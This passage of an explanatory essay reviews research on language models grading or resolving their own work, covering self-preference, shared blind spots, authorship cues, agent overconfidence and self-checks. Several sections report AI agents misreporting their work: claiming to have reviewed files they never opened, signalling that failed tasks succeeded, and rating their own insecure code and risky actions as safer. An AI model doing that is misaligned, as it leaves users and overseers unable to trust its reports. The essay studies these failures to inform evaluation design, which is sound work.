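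Even the programming result has two readings. A model may say it wrote a program because the program does what the model would have done, and may grade it leniently for the same reason. The test also left out GPT-5, the judge with the largest bias.

In the medical study, telling judges who wrote each answer reduced the average difference from 1.24 places to 1.15 on 200 questions. If judges favoured answers because they knew they had written them, the difference should have grown. Authorship labels can have stronger effects in other settings, but most of the bias in this study clearly didn't depend on them.

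### Familiar wording

A second explanation requires no recognition. A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or part of a word), and it may simply prefer text that it finds easy to predict. The usual measure of this is perplexity. For a text of n tokens, to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

The perplexity of a text is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, and 4 if the probability is 1/4. Lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model, and a model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model.

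*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) used conversations in which people had chosen between two chatbots' answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 as judge agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges.

Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the judges whose perplexity they could measure favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. This preference was similarly strong whether or not the judge had written the answer, so they concluded that familiarity might be the real cause of judges' bias towards their own answers. But they couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, which showed the clearest bias, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

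Familiarity could explain why judges favour answers from their own model family. In the panel experiment, the average token probability (a geometric mean) corresponds to a perplexity of about 2 for answers from the judge's own family and about 4 for the rest. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their regression, the family effect shrank by 61%. They describe this only as an association. Answers from the same family might be both more predictable and more highly rated because the models have similar standards for what a good answer contains.

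Familiarity explained less of the preference when judges graded against rubrics. Pombal and colleagues sorted answers by perplexity for each judge and compared only those in the most predictable quarter. If familiarity fully explained the preference, the ratio there should have been about 1. It was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Judges therefore still clearly favoured their own programs, but showed little or no preference for their own answers on the other two benchmarks. This controls for familiarity only roughly, since a judge's own answers may still be the most predictable ones within that quarter. Even so, familiar wording probably matters more when a judge picks the better of two answers than when it decides whether a program passes a test.

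In the story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues, models chose from ready-made sentences, so judges could not favour their own wording. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a set of choices 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Yet average self-preference nearly vanished after the adjustments for quality and judging ability, so a recognisable pattern of choices was apparently not enough to produce the bias.

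### Making the same mistake twice

The third and simplest explanation is that whatever led a model to a wrong answer is likely to mislead it again when it checks that answer, even if it has no preference for its own answers or for familiar prose. For example, a model that misread a medical scan may misread it again when checking, and so approve its earlier answer.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six models on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six in a new session, without seeing the conversation that had produced them or being told which model wrote them. Judges were very lenient, accepting 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average. To test whether they were more lenient towards their own errors than towards other models' errors, the researchers used a regression that controlled for how permissive each judge was and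 how convincing each model's errors were.

All six judges were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than another model's, with odds of acceptance between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A judge that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept about 78% of its own at the low end of that range and 93% at the high end.

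Jin and colleagues then had the models retry the questions they had got wrong, without showing them the earlier answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it. The earlier answer could not have influenced the new one, so the likeliest reason is a fixed gap in the model's perception or knowledge.

The pattern is similar in mathematics and general knowledge. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Models also accepted more of each other's mistakes when their solutions were more alike.

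Lu and colleagues measured how much checking helps by subtracting a model's accuracy from the accuracy of the answers that pass the check. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers that pass are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were smallest when models checked themselves. Part of the reason may be that newer models already check their work as they go. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, so the remaining errors were ones that the same kind of check had already missed.

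On difficult mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. However, all three judges found the weakest model's errors easiest to spot, so the gap may partly reflect how hard each model's errors are to detect rather than a bias towards its own answers.

Shared blind spots could explain much of the evidence, including why judges favour related models, why hiding names makes little difference, and why judges pass failed programs that they claim as their own. They don't explain everything, because a judge can also favour its own answer when neither answer is wrong. Wataoka and colleagues give the example of a request to list blue items. GPT-4 preferred its own list, which began with a reminder that it couldn't see the objects around the user, while people preferred GPT-3.5's list, which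 had no preamble. Style is a more likely explanation there than a shared blind spot.

### From answers to forecasts

A resolver usually isn't given an essay or program to judge, and in the FutureSearch study it wasn't shown the forecasts either. It therefore has little opportunity to recognise its own work or favour familiar wording, unless someone also shows it the reasoning behind the forecast. Pombal and colleagues found on IFEval that judges favoured themselves considerably more when comparing two answers than when checking one answer against a criterion, and resolving a forecast is closer to the second task. The medical and family figures come from ranking and comparing prose, so they probably overstate how much resolvers would favour their own forecasts.

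The rubric results are a better guide to forecast resolution, because grading a rubric item, like resolving a forecast, means checking whether something meets a written condition. The match is imperfect, since rubric items apply to the model's own work rather than to events in the world. For forecasts with clear criteria, the most plausible pattern seems to be the one on IFEval, where judges wrongly passed many answers but were only slightly more lenient with their own. The programming tests suggest that a precise criterion isn't enough if the resolver has to work through several steps to apply it, as it might when counting a politician's posts over a month.

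Blind spots carry over more easily, since a model that misunderstood the criteria in October may misunderstand them in the same way in January. But resolving is easier than checking an answer in one respect. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped least with factual recall, where a judge needs the same knowledge as the model that answered. A model resolving its own forecast can look up what it could not have known when it made the forecast. For example, once the CDC has published its measles count, the model only has to find and read it.

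The trouble starts when the evidence is thin, because a sensible resolver then falls back on what it thought likely beforehand. Suppose a model gave an event a probability p. Later it searches and finds no report of the event. If s is the chance of finding nothing even though the event happened, and the search would certainly find nothing if it hadn't, the probability that it happened is now

ps / (ps + 1 − p)

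For an obscure event with s = 0.5, a model that forecast 80% should still think it 67% likely that the event happened, and might resolve the question yes. A model that forecast 20% should think it 11% likely, and would resolve the question no. Each verdict favours the model's own forecast, although both models reasoned correctly from the same search. For a prominent event with s = 0.02, the two probabilities fall to 7% and 0.5%, and both models would resolve the question no.

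## The same work graded as one's own or as another's

A resolver that shares a predictor's assumptions may repeat its mistakes without knowing who made the forecast. It might also go easy on a forecast because it can see that the forecast is its own. Researchers can isolate this second effect by giving a grader the same piece of work twice and changing only whose work it appears to be. The measure is then a simple difference:

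(grade when the work appears to be the grader's own) − (grade for the same work when it doesn't)

The work's quality, style and difficulty are the same in both grades, so they cancel out of the difference between them, as does the grader's general leniency. The comparison therefore doesn't need human experts or matched answers from other models. Anything else that changes along with the apparent author, such as where the work sits in the prompt, doesn't cancel.

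### One patch in three places

A chatbot receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as written by the user or the model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) used these turns to imply authorship without stating it. The study covered ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the test of code correctness, models wrote patches (changes to a program) for reported problems in real software. The problems came from SWE-bench, a benchmark that runs tests to show whether a patch works, and were ones that an older Llama model had failed to solve. Each patch got a correctness rating on a ten-point scale, in three arrangements:

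- In the same turn, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.
- In a later turn, the patch stands in the conversation as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In a fresh context, the user presents the patch in a new conversation as a proposed solution and asks for a rating.

Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated patches that passed the tests from patches that failed. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn.

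This drop occurred because ratings rose mostly for the wrong code. Adding a point to every rating would have left their order unchanged. Correct patches may have gained less partly because they were already near the top of the scale, where a patch that scores 9 can gain only one point. Even so, a developer who relies on the ratings to catch bad patches would miss more of them.

The arrangements differ in more than apparent authorship, and models may read anything in a user's turn more critically. To check this, Khullar and colleagues put patches by other models into the grader's own earlier turn. If position alone caused the higher ratings, these patches should have gained as much as the grader's own, but the grader's own patches gained the most. With another model's code, AUROC stayed at 0.99 in the later turn. The effect seems to require both that the grader wrote the code and that the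 code appears in its own turn. Nobody has shown how the grader detects that the code is its own.

The paper is inconsistent about which model produced these AUROC figures. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, but a chart caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the comparison between a model's own code and another's also involved two different graders. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 would be unaffected, because both figures are for a model's own code. Separate results for every pairing of the ten models also show the largest rises where grader and author were the same.

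Models also tended to rate their own insecure code and risky computer actions as safer when these appeared in their own turn, and in one setting they approved unsafe patches five times as often. Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 did before answering in a test on insecure code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

These results also show how a developer could overestimate a grader. Developers commonly test a grader on a stored set of examples, often written by people or other models. A grader could score 0.99 on such a test but 0.89 when it rates code it has just written.

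### "Your own selection"

Khullar and colleagues also tested the effect of telling the grader who wrote the work. They presented insecure patches in a fresh context and told the grader that it had written them, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote them. Each model's average risk ratings under these wordings were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. The same models' ratings shifted much more when a patch appeared in their own turn of the conversation.

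Chae and colleagues found a clear effect of labels in the second half of their story-ingredient study. For each of the ten judges, they matched 40 of the judge's own selections with 40 by other models that the judge had scored about equally without labels. The judge then scored every selection twice, once with a true label and once with a false one. In one prompt the ingredients were labeled "your own selection", and in the other they were attributed to another language model. Neither prompt included a model's name, so a developer's reputation couldn't affect the result.

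The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale compared with the "other" label. The true author made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but they differed in how each label changed their scores compared with no label. The table shows these changes in average score for five judges.

| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's | Gap |
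|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

Six of the ten judges followed Gemini's pattern, raising grades for their "own" work and lowering them for the work of "others". Claude Opus 4.7 did only the first, and GPT-5.5 only the second. Averaged over all ten judges, grades rose by about 0.15 for "own" work and fell by about 0.28 for the work of "others", so roughly two-thirds of the gap came from marking other models down, which a check for inflated self-grades alone would miss.

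Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which they had another model rewrite in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. The label had no clear effect on scores for expected effectiveness.

### Do the two studies conflict?

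The results of Khullar and colleagues and of Chae and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Half a point is 5% of a 0-to-10 scale, and 0.43 points is about 7% of a 1-to-7 scale. The label effect on the proposals was only about 2% of the scale. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of stated authorship weak because placing the work in the model's own turn had a much larger effect, while Chae and colleagues call theirs significant because 4,800 gradings are enough to detect a small shift.

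The tasks also differ in how objectively they can be graded. A grader can look for a security hole in a patch, but the originality of a set of story ingredients is largely a matter of taste, so a label can influence that score more easily. The research proposals fit this explanation, since the label helped most on novelty and excitement. Chae and colleagues say they don't know whether labels would have the same effect on tasks with checkable answers.

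The two studies had no models in common either. Khullar and colleagues mostly used models from 2025, while most of the judges in the label study came out in 2026. Statements about authorship may affect newer models more, but nobody seems to have run both experiments on the same models.

A third study suggests that task type isn't the whole explanation. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models multiple-choice questions with known answers. When a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong option, which they had instructed the same model to write in an earlier session. In half of the tests, they also told the model that it had written the argument itself. The models gave up their correct answers 48.7% of the time when they weren't told this and 55.7% of the time when they were.

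The increase ranged from 0.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which gave up nearly every answer anyway, to 18.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. For GPT-5.1 it was 7 points. Nikeghbal and colleagues compared the "own" label only with no label, so attributing the argument to any other source might also have produced some of the increase.

Labels also had little effect in the medical study, where naming the authors slightly reduced self-preference. Overall, stating who wrote a work can shift its grade, but the size and direction of the shift depend on the model and on what it is grading. In the one study that directly compared stated and implied authorship, implying in the conversation that the model had written the work had the larger effect.

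### Errors that a model corrects only for the user

The later-turn results concern ratings, whereas *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether a model fixes an error. Tsui inserted the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In one example, the mistake was giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. The model explained that the answer was 2 when the user had supplied the 3, but ended its turn without correcting the 3 when it was in the model's own reply.

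Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

The blind spot measures how much less often a model reaches the right answer after its own error than after a user's. If the rates are 28% and 80%, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. It averaged 64.5% across 14 models without extended reasoning. These models clearly had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they left uncorrected. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

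This experiment changes more than authorship. After an error in its own reply, the model carried on writing, whereas after a user's error it began a new turn. Tsui therefore limits the claim to a text's role in the conversation. The errors were also artificial. In a check on real mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% when the same mistakes appeared in a user's message. The rest may include many errors that the models can't recognise, whoever presents them.

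In Tsui's tests, models trained to reason at length had a small blind spot or none. More reasoning didn't reliably help Claude Sonnet 4 in the study by Khullar and colleagues, but that study asked for a score on finished work, whereas Tsui's models could notice an error and fix it as they continued. A model that corrects itself as it works might not be a stricter grader afterwards.

### Sticking with a first answer

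Resolving one's own forecast also resembles being asked to reconsider an answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then gave each model advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and asked for a final answer. They either left the model's first answer visible in the conversation or replaced it with "xx".

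Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. It never changed its answer when the answer was visible and the advice was blank. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although this added no new information about the city.

Simple copying doesn't explain this. In a separate test with an easy question about even numbers, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one, and the model changed it about three-quarters of the time. The bias also disappeared when they told the model that the visible answer came from another model. It then changed the answer about a third of the time, whether or not the answer was visible.

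Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, got a different result with Qwen3.5-27B. Ni replayed the model's worked answer to a multiple-choice question, either as its own previous turn or as another participant's solution, and then added a note that argued for a wrong option or merely named it. When the note merely named the wrong option, replaying the answer reduced the harm by 22.3 points if it was presented as the model's own and by 22.2 points if it was presented as someone else's. The true difference could be as large as five points, but most of the protection clearly didn't depend on whose answer it appeared to be.

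The most likely reason for the disagreement is how much text the model saw. A single letter gives the model little information beyond who chose it, but a worked solution contains an argument that can persuade whoever wrote it. Ni also quoted a bare answer from another participant, which would have been the closest match to the latitude experiment, but too many of those outputs exceeded the length limit for the result to be usable. The two studies also used different models, which alone might explain the difference.

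The replayed text also made Qwen less likely to correct wrong answers. When Qwen's first answer was wrong, a short note giving the right option corrected it 80% of the time if the earlier answer was absent, and 23% of the time if its own reasoning was in view. A correct note that included an explanation still corrected it 71% of the time.

### A forecast left in view

None of these experiments tested forecasts, so applying them to resolution is an inference. Suppose a user asks a chatbot in October for the chance of 2,000 measles cases, then returns to the same conversation in January and asks whether it happened. The forecast and its reasoning are still in the model's own earlier turn, as in the later-turn condition, so the model would probably lean towards the outcome it had called likely. The resolvers in the FutureSearch study saw no forecasts, which matches the fresh-context condition.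 A resolver that reads its old forecast from a file falls somewhere between the two, because the text may be labelled with the model's name but isn't in one of the model's own turns.

The forecaster answered "will it happen?", while the resolver answers a different question, "did it happen?". *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) provides some evidence that the answer to one question can affect the answer to another. In 22 models, a yes or no to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, shifted the answer to a second question about the same thing, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. The researcher had inserted the first answer, so the model's real opinion couldn't explain the shift. But the direction of the shift varied between pairs of questions, and in one model changing the general instructions reversed it for many pairs. We can't infer from this how far a forecast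 would move a verdict.

Armstrong measures these shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. A shift of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the evidence alone makes an event 40% likely, that shift raises it to 64% and turns a no into a yes, but it would raise a 2% event to only 5%. The size of the shift is invented, but any moderate shift would work the same way. Like shared assumptions, a visible forecast would therefore matter mainly where the evidence is inconclusive.

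Several things could make the effect weaker than in the coding experiment. An 80% forecast is a much weaker commitment than a finished patch, since it allows for the event not happening. The resolver can also find new evidence, and Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to opposing advice. Ni's results suggest that the form of the evidence matters too. A resolver that can see the forecast might be more easily persuaded to grade against it by a page that explains how the CDC reached its count than by a search snippet that only states the number.

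Telling the resolver to ignore the forecast may not be enough. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) told two models to disregard a person's race and gender, and the models' decisions moved further from those they had made without that information. A fresh context avoids the problem, and *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that models also reviewed their work better in a new session than when they reviewed it repeatedly in the original one.

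The accuracy tests described earlier would miss this effect because their resolvers saw no forecast of their own. A direct test would have a model resolve the same questions from the same evidence in three conditions: with no forecast shown, with its own forecast shown as its own turn in the conversation, and with that same forecast quoted as another model's. If the verdicts moved towards the forecast in both of the last two conditions, the model would be favouring whatever forecast it could see. The results would be evidence of self-leniency only if the verdicts moved further when the forecast was presented as the model's own than when it was attributed to another model.

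## Claims of success checked against tests

Nobody seems to have run that test on forecasts, but agents constantly predict that their own work will succeed or claim that it has. Researchers can check these claims quickly by running a test suite or measuring something the agent can't see. An agent that overrates its own work might also overrate others' work, so these checks show self-leniency only if another model grades the same work. Most of the experiments don't include another model's grades.

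### Predicting one's own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents built on three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large changes to real software. Other agents built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. Some saw only the task and the existing code, some saw the work part-way through, and others reviewed the finished patch. They could read files but could not run the tests that determined whether each attempt had succeeded. The table shows their average estimates in per cent.

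| Stage | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| Finished patch, ordinary review | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| Finished patch, told to look for bugs | 61 | 62 | 47 |
| Actual success | 35 | 22 | 27 |

Gemini 3 Pro, also the main resolver in the FutureSearch study, gave finished patches an average 77% chance of passing the tests, but only 22% passed. Its estimates before the work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

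Estimates fell during the work by about as much on tasks the agent went on to solve as on tasks it failed, so the decline is weak evidence of growing realism. When reviewers saw the finished patch, the average estimates rose again, in Claude's case from 17% to 61%.

The reviewers were also poor at telling good patches from bad ones. Their AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Khullar and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.99 for code ratings in a fresh context, though on other problems. Agents that had seen only the task did slightly better than the reviewers, at 0.53 to 0.64, but the differences are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers who see a plausible patch pay less attention to what makes the task hard. On one browser task, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting that it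 couldn't look up. The reviewer of the finished patch found the logic sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

The estimates from the ordinary reviews had Brier scores of 0.40 for GPT, 0.65 for Gemini and 0.36 for Claude, all worse than the 0.25 that always estimating 50% would get.

Telling reviewers to look for bugs lowered their average estimate of success by 12 to 15 percentage points and gave the best calibration of the methods tested on finished patches. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would drop the new field from the output and gave it a 25% chance, and the fix did fail. But the bug-hunting reviewers' Brier scores were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, all worse than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%.

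The instruction lowered GPT's estimates by about the same amount for passing and failing patches, so subtracting a fixed number of points would have worked just as well. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failing patches and 5 on passing ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. The larger drops on failing patches suggest that these two models were detecting faults, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

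### What agents' own checks catch

An agent that can run its program has better evidence than one that only reads it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. Each agent attempted the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1 three times.

The final result can't show whether a solution was right when the agent checked it, so the researchers used three language models to find the point in each record where the agent first had a complete solution. They then replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh machine and ran the benchmark's official test. In one example, an agent had to finish a formal proof that n + m = m + n. Its first complete version failed to compile, and the agent read the error message, corrected the proof and compiled it again.

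The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of cases, although the basic instructions didn't include this step. When a check showed an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. But the checks exposed only 61.4% of wrong solutions. Even when a check correctly exposed an error, the agent ended with a right solution only 49.4% of the time.

These figures are averages over the ten agents. The table gives five of them, in per cent.

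| Agent | First solution right | Wrong solutions exposed | Passed solutions that were right | Exposed errors repaired | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 50 | 64 | 75 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 78 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45 | 54 | 63 | 76 | 79 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32 | 63 | 54 | 55 | 57 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 70 | 30 | 24 | 27 |
| Average of all ten | 32 | 61 | 52 | 49 | 57 |

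A solution that passed the checks was therefore only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Of 100 first solutions, about 32 were right, and the checks passed 29 of those. They also passed about 26 of the 68 wrong ones, so only 29 of the 55 solutions that passed were right, even though the checks rejected most of the wrong ones. The main reason is that wrong solutions outnumbered right ones by two to one.

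Checking still helped a lot. Accuracy rose from 32% for first solutions to 57% at the end, but that left roughly 60% of the wrong first solutions uncorrected when the agent stopped.

GPT-5.5 failed to catch half of its own wrong solutions, while the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B failed to catch only 30% of its own. The mistakes GPT-5.5 still makes are probably harder to find, as with GPT-5 on the programming tests, so its higher miss rate doesn't show that it grades more leniently.

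Luo and colleagues counted an error as "exposed" if the output of a check clearly contradicted the task, even if the agent didn't notice at first. In some of the repair failures, the agent may therefore have failed to read the output. The models that labelled the records agreed with human-checked labels in 77% to 87% of cases, on a sample of only 20 records, so the study's percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest.

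### Claiming to have read unopened files

An agent's report can be wrong about the work it did as well as the result. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of 100 to 519 files and write a short brief. The five assignments included a security audit, a check of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team's next few weeks. All the files fitted within each commercial model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

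The benchmark, OverclaimBench, matches claims to records in two steps. First, a program finds lines that appear in only one file of the collection, and counts a file as opened if any of its unique lines appear in the results of the agent's commands. Files read by subagents, the helper agents that some models give parts of a job to, also count. Then a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the agent's final report alongside the lists of opened and unopened files. If the agent missed some files, the judge decides whether the report discloses the gap, omits it, or explicitly claims a complete review.

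The rule is generous, since reading one line of a file counts as opening it. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed complete coverage, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of review misleading. The percentages below are shares of each model's incomplete reviews.

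| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Gap not mentioned | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 83% |
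| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 82% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 59% |

Models mislead in different ways. Grok-4.6 rarely claimed to have read everything, but it usually failed to mention what it had skipped. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted that it had skipped material or falsely claimed to have read everything.

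Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four serious defects in each collection, such as a backup job that reported success while failing. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more (77%), but their users at least knew about it.

In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, requiring the models to use subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%. But misleading reviews fell from about 46% of all runs to about 30%, mainly because fewer reviews were incomplete, so delegation helped users overall.

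Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward a convincing report whether or not the agent did the work, but they didn't test this. They made the assignments demanding because simpler sets didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general. One Claude model classified every report, including those from other Claude models, so a second judge would make the comparison between developers more reliable.

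### Would another model have been stricter?

Luo and colleagues compared the agents' checks only with the official tests, and Smyth and colleagues compared the reports only with the agents' records, so neither study shows how the same agents would have graded someone else's work. Luo and colleagues could find out fairly easily by having another agent check the solutions they had already replayed.

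In a small comparison, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro review their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks.

| Reviewer | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |
| Actual success on all 100 tasks | 35% | 22% |

They describe the first row as self-preference because GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and GPT's patches passed more often. The calculation used earlier for models A and B gives GPT a self-leniency of (74 − 51) − (35 − 22) = 10 points and Gemini (72 − 91) − (22 − 35) = −6 points. These figures are rough because the success rates come from all 100 tasks and may differ on the 25.

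General leniency is much larger. Both reviewers overestimated the success rate of both sets of patches, by 29 to 56 points. Replacing self-review with the other model's review would have lowered the estimate for Gemini's patches from 72% to 51%, still more than twice the true rate, and would have made the estimate for GPT's patches worse.

Requiring several models to agree wouldn't have solved the problem either. Before starting work, the three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87 of the 100 tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

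### The mirage rate

Some agents work in loops, repeatedly changing a product and deciding whether each change was an improvement. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, measure how often such a loop accepts changes that didn't help:

mirage rate = (accepted changes with no measured improvement) / (all accepted changes)

In the main task, an agent edited a website to increase sign-ups. After each edit, a simulation calculated how many of a fixed group of imaginary visitors would sign up. The agent couldn't see the simulation or its results. In one version of the loop, a change went live whenever the agent claimed it was an improvement. In another, a separate, stronger model decided. It read the changed files, the differences from the live version and its own past verdicts, but not the sign-up figures.

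Park and Choi also ran a control task where anyone could check success by reading the files. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and 40 to 80 words of text. The agent and the judge both had this list. The mirage rates were:

| Who accepted the changes | Hidden sign-up figures | Visible list of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 0.56 | 0.50 |
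| A separate judge | 0.44 | 0.00 |

The judge erred on the first task because the files contained no evidence of how the simulated visitors would respond. It could only work out things like the size of a page or the length of its text. It approved a redesigned opening section as clean and easy to use, but sign-ups fell by 23. It also rejected changes that the simulation counted as improvements, such as removing an email-verification step. The judge said this change would only add unverified sign-ups, and a real business might well agree.

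On the second task, the files contained everything needed for a correct verdict, and the judge accepted no useless changes. A second grader therefore helps when it has the evidence needed to decide the question. For the measles forecast, a separate resolver would have that evidence if it opened the CDC's table, but not if it read only the first resolver's summary.

This comparison of a self-verdict with another model's verdict doesn't measure self-leniency. The self-verdict accepted any change that the agent had made and explained, and the agent claimed an improvement every time. The self-verdict's mirage rate of 0.56 is therefore the share of the agent's changes that didn't help, 10 out of 18. The other model also judged different changes, because each version of the loop ran separately.

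The judge's rate of 0.44 is based on only nine accepted changes. The published rates imply that it accepted four of the ten changes that didn't help and five of the eight that did. Accepting changes at random from the same mix would give a rate of about 0.56, so the judge did only somewhat better than chance.

The self-verdict's 0.50 on the visible task also overstates the harm. After meeting all the requirements, the agent kept polishing the wording, and these harmless edits counted as no improvement. But on the sign-up task, accepting every change did do harm. In one run, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 after three changes and then fell to 91 after three more, all of which the agent had described as improvements. The size of these effects depends on how Park and Choi built the simulation, and they ran each version only three times.

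Even a judge with a full record of the work may not use it well. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied "false success", where an agent signals that a task is complete but the state of the system shows otherwise. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, false success accounted for 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signalled completion, and the best of the separate LLM judges had an AUROC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The judges tended to treat a long, complicated series of actions as a sign of success, and on tasks with a written closing message they trusted confident wording.

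Simple statistical classifiers reliably detected false claims of success within each benchmark, so the records contained usable clues that the LLM judges missed. However, a classifier may learn patterns that hold only for one benchmark. As in the patch reviews, using a separate judge removes any bias a model has towards its own work, but not the tendency to accept too readily that work is finished.

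### When self-assigned scores are stored

A wrong self-grade does more harm if the agent relies on it later. Some agents store past tasks with their answers and a score for each answer, then consult similar cases when they get a new task. If nobody supplies the correct answers, the agent may have to assign the scores itself.

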